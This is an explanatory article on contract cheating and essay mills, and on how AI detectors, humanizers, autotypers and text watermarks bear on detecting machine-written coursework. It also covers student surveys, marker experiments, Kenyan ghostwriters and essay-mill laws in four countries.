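# Contract cheating, AI humanizers and the limits of detecting AI-written text

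## What are essay mills, AI detectors, humanizers and text watermarks?

Contract cheating is academic misconduct in which a student has a third party complete assessed work and then hands it in as their own. Essay mills, the businesses that sell such work, are older than the web and used to advertise in newspapers or find customers by word of mouth (Lancaster, 2025, *Contract cheating*). Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, students have been able to get a passable essay from a chatbot in seconds, and a newer trade sells ways of making machine-written text pass for human writing. Universities and the companies that sell them detection software work against that trade, and several AI developers have more recently joined them by adding a hidden mark to the text their models write.

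### Bought work and copied work

The term "contract cheating" dates from June 2006. The computer scientists Robert Clarke and Thomas Lancaster (2006) introduced it in *Eliminating The Successor To Plagiarism?* and defined it as handing in, for academic credit, work that the student has paid a contractor to write. They had looked through jobs on RentACoder, a site where clients post programming work and freelancers bid for it, and judged that 12.3% of the requests came from students who wanted their coursework done. Of the 236 buyers they identified, only 8.1% had posted a single request, and more than half had asked for two to seven pieces of work.

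The definition of contract cheating no longer requires payment. *Contracting to Cheat in Higher Education* (2022), the guidance for universities from the UK's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA), counts any third party whose help the rules forbid, so it covers both a company that charges and a sister who writes the essay as a favour. All of QAA's examples of third parties are people or firms, and a chatbot fits the wording badly. Lancaster's 2025 primer leaves more room for counting chatbots, since it exempts AI that helps a student learn but not AI that completes the assessed work.

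An essay mill completes students' assignments for a fee, usually taking orders online and passing them to freelance writers. QAA believes there are well over 1,000 essay mills, though it concedes that nobody can count them accurately, and says prices start at £20. Some are registered companies with offices, and others are one person with a computer. They also sell lab reports, program code and whole dissertations, with invented data where needed. Some also sell ready-made essays.

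Copied text has a source that can be found, and universities look for it with similarity checkers, software that compares a submission with stored texts and marks the passages that match. The checker from Turnitin, whose software many universities use, searches current and archived web pages, journals and periodicals, and papers previously submitted by students around the world. It reports the percentage of the submission that matches any of these texts. Turnitin stresses that this percentage is not a plagiarism score. Correctly cited quotations also raise it, so the instructor has to decide what each match means.

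A newly written essay from a freelancer is in none of those collections, so it scores low for the same reason an honest essay does. A ready-made essay is more likely to be caught, because the first buyer's copy may already be among the stored student papers when the second buyer submits. Lancaster and Clarke (2007), in *Assessing Contract Cheating Through Auction Sites*, pointed out that bought work is original, so tools that look for shared text will miss it. Six years later Clarke and Lancaster (2013), in *Commercial Aspects Of Contract Cheating*, had a collection of 14,438 attempts to cheat and still knew of no automated tool that could detect contract cheating.

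Essay mills made undetectability a selling point before AI was involved. *What can essay mills teach us about artificial intelligence?*, a post from about 2023 on the British Educational Research Association's blog, reports that many mills ran their essays through Turnitin, the same software universities used, and sent the buyer the clean report along with the essay. Turnitin confirmed to the two academics who wrote the post that any private company could buy access.

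### Detectors, humanizers and hidden marks

A chatbot writes each essay from scratch, so its work passes a similarity checker much as a ghostwriter's does. Universities therefore bought AI detectors, which estimate from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, using regularities in how models choose words. Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram all sell one. Detectors need enough prose to analyze, and Turnitin sets the minimum for English at 300 words. Turnitin's model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, labels the sentences above a certain score as AI, and reports the percentage of sentences labeled.

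An instructor can compare a matching web page with the student's paragraph, but an AI detector's percentage comes with no source to compare. Turnitin warns in *Using the AI Writing Report* that the result should not be the sole basis for action against a student.

A humanizer is a tool that rewrites AI text so that AI detectors classify it as human writing. It needs only the text, and anyone with a subscription can use it. Public league tables compare these tools. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) takes its data from one that runs 11 commercial humanizers on the same 33 AI-written texts every month and publishes the scores that seven commercial detectors give the results. Essay mills also offer this service, with people doing the rewriting. In Turnitin's *How essay mills make it easy to buy an essay*, Lancaster mentions hearing of students who draft with a chatbot and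 then hire a writer to rework the draft until detectors no longer flag it. Turnitin sells AI detection, so it has an interest in such stories, but the mills do advertise the service openly.

Some teachers stopped relying on the finished text and began asking for process evidence, meaning a record of how a student wrote it, such as drafts, keystrokes or the version history that Word and Google Docs keep. A thousand words that appear all at once look like a paste from a chatbot. An autotyper is designed to get around that check by typing finished text into a document slowly, with pauses, typos and corrections. It needs access to the document to do this. *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era*, a New York Times story reprinted in 2026 by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, reports that one such app advertises "believable typos and fixes" and that some companies sell detection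 tools to schools and rewriting tools to students.

AI developers can act earlier than any of these, while the model is still writing. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that readers cannot notice but that someone with a secret key can test for. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its future Claude models would write watermarked text. OpenAI followed in October with a plan for ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, starting in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Each company's test covers only its own models, and Sharma (2026) reports in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* that edits and short texts make detection harder. OpenAI is also opening its detector to researchers first, a choice it defends in *Our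 approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), so a lecturer who suspects an essay may not be able to run the test.

Watermarks are one way to establish provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and how it was made. Another is signed metadata, a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that records the file's origin. The main standard for it is C2PA. The company whose tool made the file signs the note, and anyone checking it needs the file with the note still attached. OpenAI runs a public checker for its images and audio, described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI also warns that editing, converting or merely sharing a file can strip the note, and that a missing note proves nothing. The method is easy to defeat for essays, because pasting text from a chat window into a blank document leaves any such note behind.

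### Two kinds of error

An AI detector gives a text a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the text counts as AI-written. For example, a detector might score 200 essays between 0 and 1, of which students wrote 100 themselves and a chatbot wrote the other 100. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Score | Human essays | AI essays |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 70 | 5 |
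| 0.2 to 0.4 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 8 | 15 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 25 |
| above 0.8 | 1 | 45 |

With the threshold at 0.6, the detector flags 5 of the human essays and 70 of the AI essays. Its false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags, is 5%. Its detection rate, the share of AI texts it flags, is 70%, and the 30 AI essays it misses are false negatives. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves only one student falsely accused, but the detector then misses 55 AI essays. Lowering it to 0.4 catches 85 of the AI essays, but 13 students then have to defend their own work. Because the two groups' scores overlap, any change in the threshold that reduces one kind of error increases the other.

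AUROC rates a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI essay scores higher than a randomly chosen human essay. The table allows 10,000 such pairs, and the AI essay scores higher in about 9,200 of them if pairs in the same band count half, so the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score human essays higher than AI essays. Wang and colleagues got 0.37 and 0.39 from two published detectors on passages that 2026 models had rewritten in a deliberately machine-like style.

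Even with an AUROC of 0.92, the detector here misses more than half of the AI essays if the university accepts only one false accusation in a hundred. Real products also miss many AI texts despite a high AUROC. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite abstracts that scholars had published between 2013 and 2015, before chatbots. GPTZero reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the lightest rewrites, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged only 38% of them and none of the originals.

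They also tested different thresholds on abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and the results changed less than in the invented table. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 increased the share of AI rewrites that Pangram missed from 10.5% to 13.8%, and reduced the share of originals it flagged from 15.8% to 14.9%. Some of those recent authors may have used AI, so the flags on originals may not all be mistakes. Few texts scored in the middle of the scale, so a university would gain little from adjusting the threshold there.

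Turnitin accepts that it will miss some AI text in order to avoid flagging human writing. For example, a paper it marks as 50% AI could actually be 65% AI. It aims to flag fewer than one in 100 human-written documents, and it shows no figure when the result is under 20%.

The chance that a flagged student cheated also depends on how many of the essays are AI-written, so neither rate is enough to work it out. At the 0.6 threshold, the detector in the example flags 70 chatbot essays and 5 student essays. If there had been only 10 AI essays alongside the 100 human ones, it would have flagged 7 AI essays and 5 human ones.

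### One essay from order to mark

Suppose a student in 2015 has to write a 1,500-word essay. She sends the question and the deadline to an essay mill, pays, and receives an essay with a similarity report. When she submits it, the university's checker matches little beyond the quotations and the bibliography. The cheating goes undetected unless the marker notices that the prose does not sound like her.

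In 2026 a student can start with a chatbot. If the chatbot's developer watermarks text, the draft contains the watermark. A humanizer then rewords the draft, which weakens any watermark because the pattern consists of word choices. Rewording may also damage the essay. In Wang and colleagues' data, all 11 tools changed or lost a number, a name or a quoted phrase in at least 35% of the documents that contained one. An autotyper then gives the document a plausible editing history. Turnitin returns two independent percentages, one for similarity and one for AI. If the AI percentage is between 1 and 19, the instructor sees an asterisk instead of a number.

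A student who has a chatbot polish the wording of her own ideas could be more likely to be flagged than one who uses a humanizer. Karr and colleagues found that the detector Pangram flagged 80% of the lightest AI rewrites of recent abstracts, but a humanizer cut the share of AI rewrites that Pangram or GPTZero caught to 4% or less. They tested published abstracts rather than student essays, and their prompt asked for more than a grammar check, so the figures may not apply to coursework.

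The humanizer in that test was Undetectable AI. A tool of the same name came last for evasion in the October 2026 league table that Wang and colleagues analysed. On average, the seven detectors gave its output a 13% probability of being human. Both results can be right, since the texts, the detectors and perhaps the version of the tool were different. A student, though, has to get past one university's detector at one setting, rather than the average of seven. She can often try her text on a detector beforehand, and if one tool fails she can pay for another.

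Her willingness to go on paying is a kind of evidence that a test on a fixed set of texts cannot provide, but it is hard to interpret. The Star found honest students who also pay US$10 to US$20 a month, because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. A buyer who is never caught cannot tell whether the tool worked or nobody checked. What does the behaviour of paying customers show about detection that laboratory tests do not?

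## How many students bought work that could not be traced, and what moved them?

Long before humanizers existed, students were paying essay mills for work that no similarity checker could match to a source. Their choices are early evidence of how students weigh the chance of being caught. These buyers are hard to count because universities know only about the ones they catch, so researchers have mostly had to ask students to admit to buying work.

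### Asking students to confess

In 2018 Phil Newton, who studies academic misconduct, combined surveys from 65 studies going back to 1978, with 71 samples and 54,514 students in total. Most samples asked students whether they had ever paid someone else to do an assignment, but 19 used looser wording that also counted work obtained for free. Overall, 3.52% of the students said yes. In the samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%, which Newton extrapolated to 31 million students worldwide.

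Some of that increase is probably real, since other kinds of cheating also rose over the same years. But most of the larger studies came from North America, and the recent samples with the highest rates came from elsewhere, so part of the trend may be a change in where researchers surveyed students. About 70% of the samples were made up of volunteers. Where Newton could calculate a response rate, the median was 17%. The estimate of 31 million relies on these volunteers being similar to other students.

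Bretag, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Contract cheating: A survey of Australian university students*, found much lower numbers in a much larger survey. In late 2016, 14,086 students at eight universities responded, 4.38% of those enrolled. Of these, 5.78% had cheated in at least one of five ways, but one of the five was helping someone else in an exam. Only 2.2% had obtained an assignment to hand in, usually from another student, a friend or a relative. Of the 286 who answered the follow-up questions, 196 had submitted the work and 38 said that money had changed hands. Those 38 are under 0.3% of the students who answered the original question.

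Students who bought work have good reason to hide it in surveys, since many universities suspend or expel students for contract cheating. In more than half of Newton's samples, the researchers did not report telling students that their answers were anonymous. People who volunteer for surveys also tend to be older, female and well educated, while the students most likely to admit cheating are young, male and struggling. Newton therefore thinks his figures are too low.

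In 2022 the psychologist Guy Curtis and his colleagues tried to correct for this by rewarding honesty. They surveyed 4,098 students at six Australian universities and six independent colleges, giving some the usual instructions and offering others donations to charity for telling the truth. They couldn't check the answers, so they used the "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring method from the economist Drazen Prelec. According to the Times Higher Education article *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’*, it gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

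For example, suppose students predict on average that 5% will admit to buying an essay, and 8% do. Prelec's method scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, and rewards accurate predictions separately. "Yes" scores log(8/5), or about 0.47, and "no" scores log(92/95), or about −0.03. A student who has bought an essay tends to think that buying is more common than other students suppose. She therefore expects "yes" to exceed its predicted share, so admitting the purchase gives her the best expected score.

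With the incentive, 2.46 times as many students admitted to submitting ghost-written work. Curtis and his colleagues then estimated that 7.9% of students buy and submit assignments from commercial services. Their estimate for pre-written work from commercial file-sharing sites was 11.4%. Curtis explains in Universitas' interview *Guy Curtis* that the estimates combine what students admit about themselves with their guesses about how many others cheat and how many of those would admit it. For example, if 3% confess and students think only one buyer in three would admit it, the true rate could be 9%.

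The 2.46 ratio is the firmer result because it comes from comparing two groups of students. The 7.9% estimate also relies on students' guesses about each other, which campus rumour could inflate. The incentive also doesn't correct for students who never open the survey. Still, ordinary surveys had put commercial contract cheating in Australia at around 2% at most, which seems too low if rewarding honesty more than doubles the number of students who confess.

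### What markers notice

Buyers' risk of being caught depended mostly on the people marking their essays. In a survey of 916 academics by Rowena Harper and colleagues, two-thirds thought they had come across contract cheating at least once, but nobody knows how often they were right or how many cases they missed.

Markers seem not to notice bought essays when they have no reason to look for them. In a 2016 experiment by Lines, markers graded 26 history assignments from essay mills without knowing their source. They suspected none and passed most of them. Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) got the same result with two essays and ten markers in *Contract cheating in UK higher education*. They had posed as "Ryan", a final-year management student, and ordered a 2,000-word essay on branding.

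The researchers paid one mill £250 for an essay of upper-second standard, which arrived two days early. A second mill took £170 for a first-class essay that never came, and the researchers had to reclaim the money through their credit card. A third charged £370.50 for the replacement. The ten markers gave the cheaper essay an average of 60.3 and the more expensive one 59.5. Only two thought the more expensive essay deserved a first; one marker gave it 50 and another gave it 85. No mark for either essay was below 40, the usual pass mark, so Ryan would have passed with either. Turnitin matched 24% of one essay and 14% of the other to existing texts, and neither figure would have prompted an investigation at the researchers' own universities. The third mill had claimed a 6% match in a report enclosed with its essay.

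Markers do better when they know that some of the essays are bought. In *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers 20 psychology assignments, six of which they had bought. The markers spotted 62% of the bought work and cleared 96% of the genuine work. In their larger study, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), 15 markers in four subjects did worse, catching 58% of the bought assignments and wrongly suspecting 17% of the real ones.

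The researchers then ran a three-hour workshop. Markers argued over four of the assignments that had caused the most mistakes, learned which ones were bought, and listed warning signs for their subject. On a fresh set of 20 assignments, they caught 82% of the bought work and wrongly suspected 13% of the genuine work. Only the improvement in detection was statistically significant.

In both studies 30% of the assignments were bought, a higher share than in any ordinary class. If 10 essays in a class of 200 were bought, trained markers with the same accuracy would catch about 8 of them and wrongly suspect about 25 honest students. The markers would also need proof, rather than a suspicion about style, before the university could punish anyone.

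Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's results are more informative than a television test that seemed to contradict them. Deakin University's *Don't believe Good Morning America* recounts that the programme showed four former admissions officers one bought essay and four real ones, and none picked the bought one. Four people choosing at random would all miss it about 41% of the time.

### What students would pay

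People who buy essays take a small risk of a large penalty. In *Contract cheating & the market in essays*, Rigby, Burton and colleagues (2015) studied how much that risk matters. They recruited 90 students at three UK universities two or three weeks before a real assignment was due. Each student made eight hypothetical choices between buying one of three essays and buying none. The essays differed in price (£25 to £100), grade, chance of being caught (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100) and penalty (zero for the course or repeating the year). Students also predicted the grade they would get by writing the essay themselves. A separate set of gambles, which paid out in cash, measured each student's appetite for risk.

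Half of the students never chose to buy, and seven always did. The statistical model sorted the students into a group that would almost never buy and a group that would buy on the right terms and responded strongly to changes in them. The table gives the most that a student in the second group would pay for a first-class essay if she expected a third, the lowest pass, for her own. The £277 is the researchers' figure, and the others follow from the weights they estimated.

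| Chance of being caught | Zero for the course | Repeat the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £277 | about £195 |
| 1 in 100 | about £215 | about £40, not reliably above zero |

Raising only the risk of being caught or only the penalty lowered the price students would pay by a similar amount, so a university that rarely catches anyone can partly make up for it with harsher punishment, and vice versa. Demand largely collapsed only when both were high, and even the high risk was just a 1% chance of being caught. Students who expected a first for their own work would pay £93 for a first-class essay under the mildest conditions, presumably just to avoid writing it.

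The students were choosing on paper, so they may have bought more freely than they would have with their own money. But academics were in the room, which may have made some students reluctant to admit that they would cheat. The researchers also guaranteed the grade, and Medway and colleagues' purchases show that such guarantees are unreliable. Rigby and colleagues describe buyers' forums full of complaints about poor or missing work. They also note that some mills punish buyers who pay with stolen cards by posting the essay online, where Turnitin can find it.

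### The buyer's sum

Rigby and colleagues draw on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, which treats an offence as a choice with costs and benefits. In its simplest form, a student buys if

B > p + qF

where B is what the essay is worth to her, p is its price, q is the chance she thinks there is of being caught, and F is the penalty expressed in money. B includes the hours saved and the better mark, less any discomfort she feels about cheating. For some students that discomfort is so great that B is negative and no price will tempt them.

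Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the 100 students in a year group considers the penalty as bad as losing £10,000. An essay is worth more than £400 to 4 of them, between £300 and £400 to 3, between £220 and £300 to 5, and between £70 and £220 to 18. The other 70 value it at less than £70 or would never cheat.

| Service | Price | Chance of being caught | Price plus expected penalty | Buyers |
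|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay mill | £200 | 2% | £400 | 4 |
| Safer mill | £200 | 1% | £300 | 7 |
| Cheaper mill | £20 | 2% | £220 | 12 |
| Cheaper and safer | £20 | 0.5% | £70 | 30 |

The four original customers would switch to the last service, since it saves each of them £330. The other 26 buyers are new. They had considered the essay mill too expensive or too risky, so no count of its customers would include them. Inconvenience also deters buyers. Newton cites a Nigerian survey in which 8.2% of students admitted to buying work, a figure its author considered low, partly because paper mills required credit cards and few Nigerians used them.

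When cheating is nearly free, most of its cost is the risk of being caught. If a student using a free chatbot fears a 2% chance of being caught, her expected loss is £200. A tool that she believes will cut the chance to 0.5% is worth up to £150 to her, even if she is wrong. The amount she pays is therefore evidence of how much risk she thinks she faces, and only indirect evidence of how well the tool works.

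Rigby and colleagues estimated that a harsher penalty cut the price students would pay by about £85 when the risk of being caught was 1 in 1,000, and by about £175 when it was 1 in 100. The effect roughly doubled, but it would have grown tenfold if students had multiplied the risk by the penalty. A sample of 90 is too small to establish the exact ratio, but students seem to treat a tiny risk as larger than it is. If so, a university could deter some of them by making detection seem possible, even if it rarely catches anyone.

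### Short of time, English or good teaching

Many researchers and teachers would say the important question is why an essay is worth so much to some students, and this calculation leaves it out.

Essay mills themselves advertise time pressure as a reason to buy. One of the sites that Medway and colleagues studied promised students that their stress "instantly disappears". Buyers tend to order late. *Turnaround time and market capacity in contract cheating* gives an average of five days between order and deadline for university-level work. In *Who wrote this?*, an account of teaching in a UK business school, Sweeney (2023) quotes a student leader who blames long hours in badly paid jobs. Rigby and colleagues found no evidence that having a part-time job made students more willing to buy, but with a sample of 90 they could easily have missed a modest effect.

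The evidence on language is stronger but mixed. In the survey by Curtis and his colleagues, having a first language other than English was the strongest demographic predictor of buying. In Rigby and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 18 students with English as an additional language chose to buy at least once, compared with 30 of the other 72. After allowing for other differences, Bretag and colleagues found that speaking a language other than English at home predicted getting help in exams but not obtaining assignments. They also found no sign that these students took cheating less seriously. Among students who admitted to cheating, about 92% said that obtaining an assignment to submit was wrong, whichever language they spoke at home.

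Students who were dissatisfied with teaching were more likely to have obtained an assignment, as were men and students who saw "lots of opportunities to cheat". Of the students who had cheated, 55% agreed that their lecturers made sure they understood what an assignment required, compared with 70% of the rest. Poor teaching may push students towards cheating, but students who have stopped paying attention may also judge their lecturers more harshly. In the BERA post on essay mills, academics blame the running of universities as markets, which they say leaves students overworked and disconnected, but they give no data on buyers.

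From 2020, Sweeney required his students to submit an outline, gave them individual feedback on it, and let them cite only works from the reading list or official and institutional sources. The citation rule would be awkward for a ghostwriter who had never seen the course. Suspicious essays fell to between 10 and 15 in cohorts of about 180, and fewer still in 2022, but about 40% of students still failed. He concludes that the buyers were mostly very weak students who would have failed anyway. His count depends on markers' suspicions, which the Deakin experiments give reason to distrust. He also changed the support and the rules at the same time, so the fall could be due to either.

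All of this is consistent with the buyer's sum, since a student who is short of time or English has a larger B. In Rigby and colleagues' experiment, the students who expected the worst grades would pay the most. The disagreement is about what a university should do. Better detection raises q for everyone, including honest students whom markers wrongly suspect, while feedback on a draft outline lowers B for the students most tempted to buy.

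### Surveys about AI

Research on AI in assessed work has so far shown more about what students could do than about how many do it. In November 2026, England's university regulator, the Office for Students, and the charity Advance HE published research based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. According to Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, the research concluded that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard, sometimes in minutes, and that it was "frequently possible" to do so without reliable detection. Goldbach sells software that records how students write, so the finding suits his business. Most of the people consulted were staff, and their opinion that cheating is easy does not show how many students cheat.

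Even if a survey gave a rate for AI use, that rate would not be comparable with Newton's 3.52% or Curtis's 7.9%. Buying an essay is a single act that nearly every student knows is forbidden, whereas "using AI for assessed work" could mean checking grammar, asking for an explanation of a theory or handing in a chatbot's essay, and many courses allow the first two. Students who have done only what their course allows are less likely to hide it, so multiplying the answers by 2.46 would not reliably correct them. Adding the two rates together would also count some students twice, such as those who pay a writer to rework a chatbot's draft.

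Separate surveys also cannot show whether the students who stopped ordering from essay mills after ChatGPT appeared now hand in chatbot essays instead. Researchers would have to ask the same students about both practices and reward them for telling the truth.

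## What did chatbots and new laws do to essay mills?

Student surveys cannot show whether chatbots replaced essay mills, but the mills' writers noticed when orders stopped arriving. Many of these writers are young Kenyan graduates, whose trade researchers and reporters were following well before ChatGPT. Over the same period, New Zealand, Australia, Ireland and England made it an offence to sell assessed work to students. England's law and ChatGPT both date from 2022, so separating their effects takes some care.

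### From the website to the writer

Kenyans call essay-mill work "academic writing". For her Oxford doctoral thesis, *The White-Collar Hustle*, Walker (2019) studied 27 current and former writers, all students or recent graduates. Most wrote part-time while studying, to get through a period without work, or to top up a salary. Kenya's universities were producing more graduates than its professions could employ. One advert she collected offered 500 shillings (about US$5) a page to writers who knew the main referencing styles and submitted original work.

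Few of these writers deal with the student, and many do not deal with the mill either. Many of the websites are based in the US or Eastern Europe, show white faces as their writers and keep up to half the fee, according to the BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* (2021). Writers need an account to take orders from a site, and some sites set an academic test first, so accounts with good reviews have resale value. Kennedy, a former teacher, told the BBC he had bought more than ten accounts, some for as much as 500,000 shillings (£3,300). He employs other people to write and makes about £1,000 a month.

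*The 3 a.m. Phone Call* (Melia, Wahu and colleagues, 2023) describes teams like Kennedy's as small firms in which an account manager brings in orders and hands them to writers. The manager competes for each order on a "bid" account but can claim orders directly on a "take" account. Some accounts allow several claims at once, and the researchers saw one for sale that allowed 65. Most orders are due within a day or two, so nobody could fill 65 alone. The researchers conclude that the sites know they are dealing with middlemen.

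The site and the account holder each take a share of what the customer pays. David, a student who wrote for an account holder, told the BBC that he got 250 shillings ($2.28) a page. KQED's *Before ChatGPT, There Were 'Shadow Scholars'* (2025) gives $8 a page as an example of what a site charges. If the site kept half, the account holder would have about $1.70 left after paying David. Eloise King, who directed the documentary *The Shadow Scholars*, puts the writer's share at about 30%, which would be $2.40 of the $8.

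Earnings depend mostly on a writer's place in this chain. In a 2018 survey by Melia and colleagues, the median online worker made 25,000 shillings a month, and most earned between $200 and $400. One academic writer in a New York Times report, reprinted by The Independent, made $320 in her best month, more than she had ever earned before. Context's *Why pay ghost writers in Kenya when AI can do your essays?* (2023) reported that a 22-year-old with three accounts and a staff of student writers made $3,000 to $7,000 in a good month.

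Patricia Kingori, the Oxford sociologist whose research the documentary follows, told KQED that writers set alarms for one or two in the morning, Kenyan time, when British students with an essay due the next day give up and look for help. Melia and colleagues think this night work is one reason women made up only 13% of the active academic writers in their survey. For *Kenya's "Fake Essay" Writers and the Light they Shine on Assumptions* (2021), Kingori interviewed a woman with a master's degree in public health who wrote nursing assignments. She felt it was sometimes wrong, since the buyers would be treating patients, but she needed the money.

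### Forty thousand writers

Reports on the trade often put the number of writers at 40,000 in Nairobi alone. The Guardian's *Inside the world of Kenya's 'shadow scholars' paid to write essays* (2025) uses the figure, and so does KQED. It goes back at least to Kingori's 2021 article, which calls "over 40,000" a conservative estimate and cites three works for it. One of them, Citizen Digital's *University students in Europe, US paying Kenyans to do their academic work*, gives no number of writers, only a value of $1 billion for the world market. The other two are a 2016 journal article about dissertation services and a 2019 conference paper by Melia and others, whose data are the best available but measure something different.

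Melia and colleagues combined their 2018 survey with an index of online labour and estimated that 36,452 Kenyans were earning money from online work, with a 95% interval of 25,000 to 53,700. This includes every kind of online job, such as transcription, data entry and web design. In the survey, 40% of respondents were academic writers, and applying that share to the estimate gives about 14,600 people. When the researchers asked online workers to guess the share, the average answer was 66.5%, or about 24,200 people. Some had answered only "writing", so they may also have been counting people who write blog posts and product descriptions. Academic writers and these other writers together made up 66% of the survey. Even the top of the interval combined with the higher share gives only 35,700 academic writers in all of Kenya.

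The true number could still be higher. The survey was not representative, and HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, points out that several people can work behind one account. The trade may have grown after 2018, and Kingori thinks the number of writers may double at the end of a semester. But nobody seems to have counted 40,000 academic writers in Nairobi. Walker wrote in 2019 that the number was unknown, though she repeated an estimate of 20,000. She found about 2,700 Kenyans offering academic writing on each of two freelance sites, Upwork and Freelancer.com, and some were probably on both.

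Estimates of the industry's value and number of customers are even weaker. King values the industry at $15 billion, fifteen times the figure in the Citizen Digital story. Times Higher Education's *'The Shadow Scholars'* (2025) reports that "conservative estimates" put the number of students who have used essay mills at about 37 million. Newton's shaky extrapolation from surveys gave 31 million.

### After ChatGPT

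Langat, a Kenyan maths graduate who had written for about 30 students since 2018, told Context in 2023 that his income fell sharply at the start of that year because "everyone had rushed to use the AI tools". It then recovered, which he attributed to lecturers learning to recognise AI text. Harold, a student in Wisconsin, said he went back to paying Kenyan writers after a professor returned work he had done with ChatGPT.

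The recovery did not last for everyone. In a People Daily article from about 2025, *Kenya's academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs*, a Nairobi writer with more than six years in the trade said work had become very hard to find since the previous year, except for writers with established clients. Another spent her days refreshing her email. King told KQED that AI had definitely cut writers' incomes, though many in the Facebook group she followed still believed they wrote better than a chatbot.

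That group grew from about 60,000 members in 2020 to roughly three times as many in 2023. King interprets this as growth in the industry, but membership is weak evidence of the number of orders. Context describes a Facebook group of more than 170,000 that included students as well as writers, and writers who have lost clients have good reason to join.

These accounts come from a few people, and reporters tend to look for those with dramatic stories. The measured data cover a different market. People Daily cites a Harvard Business School report that demand for digital freelancers had dropped by 21% since the launch of AI chatbots, and by 30% in writing. Those figures are for jobs that clients post on freelance platforms, such as writing product descriptions. They make the writers' story more believable, since some academic writers also work on Upwork and much of the work is similar. But they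 can't be used to estimate how many essay orders disappeared, because students who hide their purchases may have behaved quite differently from businesses that wanted cheaper copy.

Writers can still sell some services that a chatbot's essay does not provide. Kennedy's team completed up to 200 essays or online exams a month, which meant logging in as the student. A writer called Vanessa told Citizen Digital that some clients never attended their online classes and left all the tasks to someone else. Someone working inside a student's account can also write drafts there, so the record of the writing would look normal even though the student hadn't done it.

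The other service is repairing AI text. Students send in a chatbot's essay, and the writer checks the references, removes invented facts and rewrites the prose so that it no longer looks like AI. Kingori says writers charge more for this than for ordinary work because it takes more expertise. Other writers use AI themselves. Kevin, a long-time writer, told People Daily that he now drafts with AI and sells "premium editing", though everyone else is trying to do the same. A student who pays extra for a human writer may therefore still get an essay drafted by a chatbot.

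### The mill as an app

In autumn 2023, the legal researchers Gaumann and Veale (2024, *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*) searched for essay mills that had adopted AI. They used ordinary search engines and the archives of adverts that EU law requires large platforms to publish. They found many sellers by searching for words such as "essay", "coursework" and "dissertation".

Some services were essay mills that used AI to write faster. EssayAid, which advertised on TikTok and claimed UK registration, promised an essay within 24 hours "with the power of AI". AITaskWizard cost $3.99 a month, targeted British school pupils and included a humanizer. Others helped students finish text they had already generated. Sourcely found real publications to cite in it, so that students could avoid the false references that teachers commonly believe give AI away.

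Several firms sold both rewriting tools and tools to check the result. Quillbot, which belongs to the company behind the study site Course Hero, rewrote text and, in a premium version for $100 a year, resold access to the plagiarism detector Copyleaks. A student could reword a passage and see in the same place whether a checker would flag it. Quillbot did not advertise this as a way of beating detectors. Phrasly, by contrast, published a guide called "How to Bypass Turnitin", ran Google adverts in Britain about getting past AI detectors, and offered a refund if a detector caught the result. The refund offer suggests that Phrasly expected most buyers not to claim one, but it doesn't establish whether the tool worked.

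This arrangement gives the firm a reason to keep its customers anxious, because they buy more rewriting when its checker flags more text. Essay mills had already been selling clean Turnitin reports, one with each essay, but these firms could sell a subscription to a worried student who had written everything herself.

Gaumann and Veale think most of the tools were thin "wrappers", websites or apps that pass the student's request to a large developer's model and return the answer, perhaps after some extra processing. Students could get much the same from the model directly. A 2017 study of 26 essay-mill websites found that all of them had terms telling buyers not to submit the work as their own. None of the AI essay mills had such a clause, but OpenAI forbade academic dishonesty in its usage policy.

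### What four countries ban

California passed an essay-mill law in 1976, and 17 American states now have something similar. The newer laws in the table differ mainly in what a prosecutor has to prove about the seller's state of mind. The record in the last column comes from Gaumann and Veale and runs to about the end of 2023.

| Country | What the seller must not do | Is intent needed? | Maximum penalty | Record |
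|---|---|---|---|---|
| England (2022) | Complete all or part of a student's assignment commercially, or advertise this | No, but sellers have a defence if they could not have known | Fine | No prosecutions |
| Australia (2019) | Provide or advertise a cheating service | Not as to whether the work is a substantial part of the student's own task | Two years in prison for commercial sellers, and a fine of about A$156,500 | One court injunction; 40 websites blocked |
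| Ireland (2019) | Provide assignments, take a student's place, or advertise | Yes for providing assignments, no for taking the student's place | Five years in prison and €100,000 | No cases reported |
| New Zealand (2011) | Provide or advertise cheating services | Yes, to give a student an unfair advantage | Fine of NZ$10,000 | Apparently one case |

New Zealand's qualifications authority heard that a company called Ateama was selling assignments to Chinese students, and in 2014 the police went to court to seize the company's property. The authority can enter premises and order firms to comply, but it cannot prosecute them. Critics of the New Zealand law, including members of the House of Lords, objected that intent is too hard to prove when every mill says it sells only model answers.

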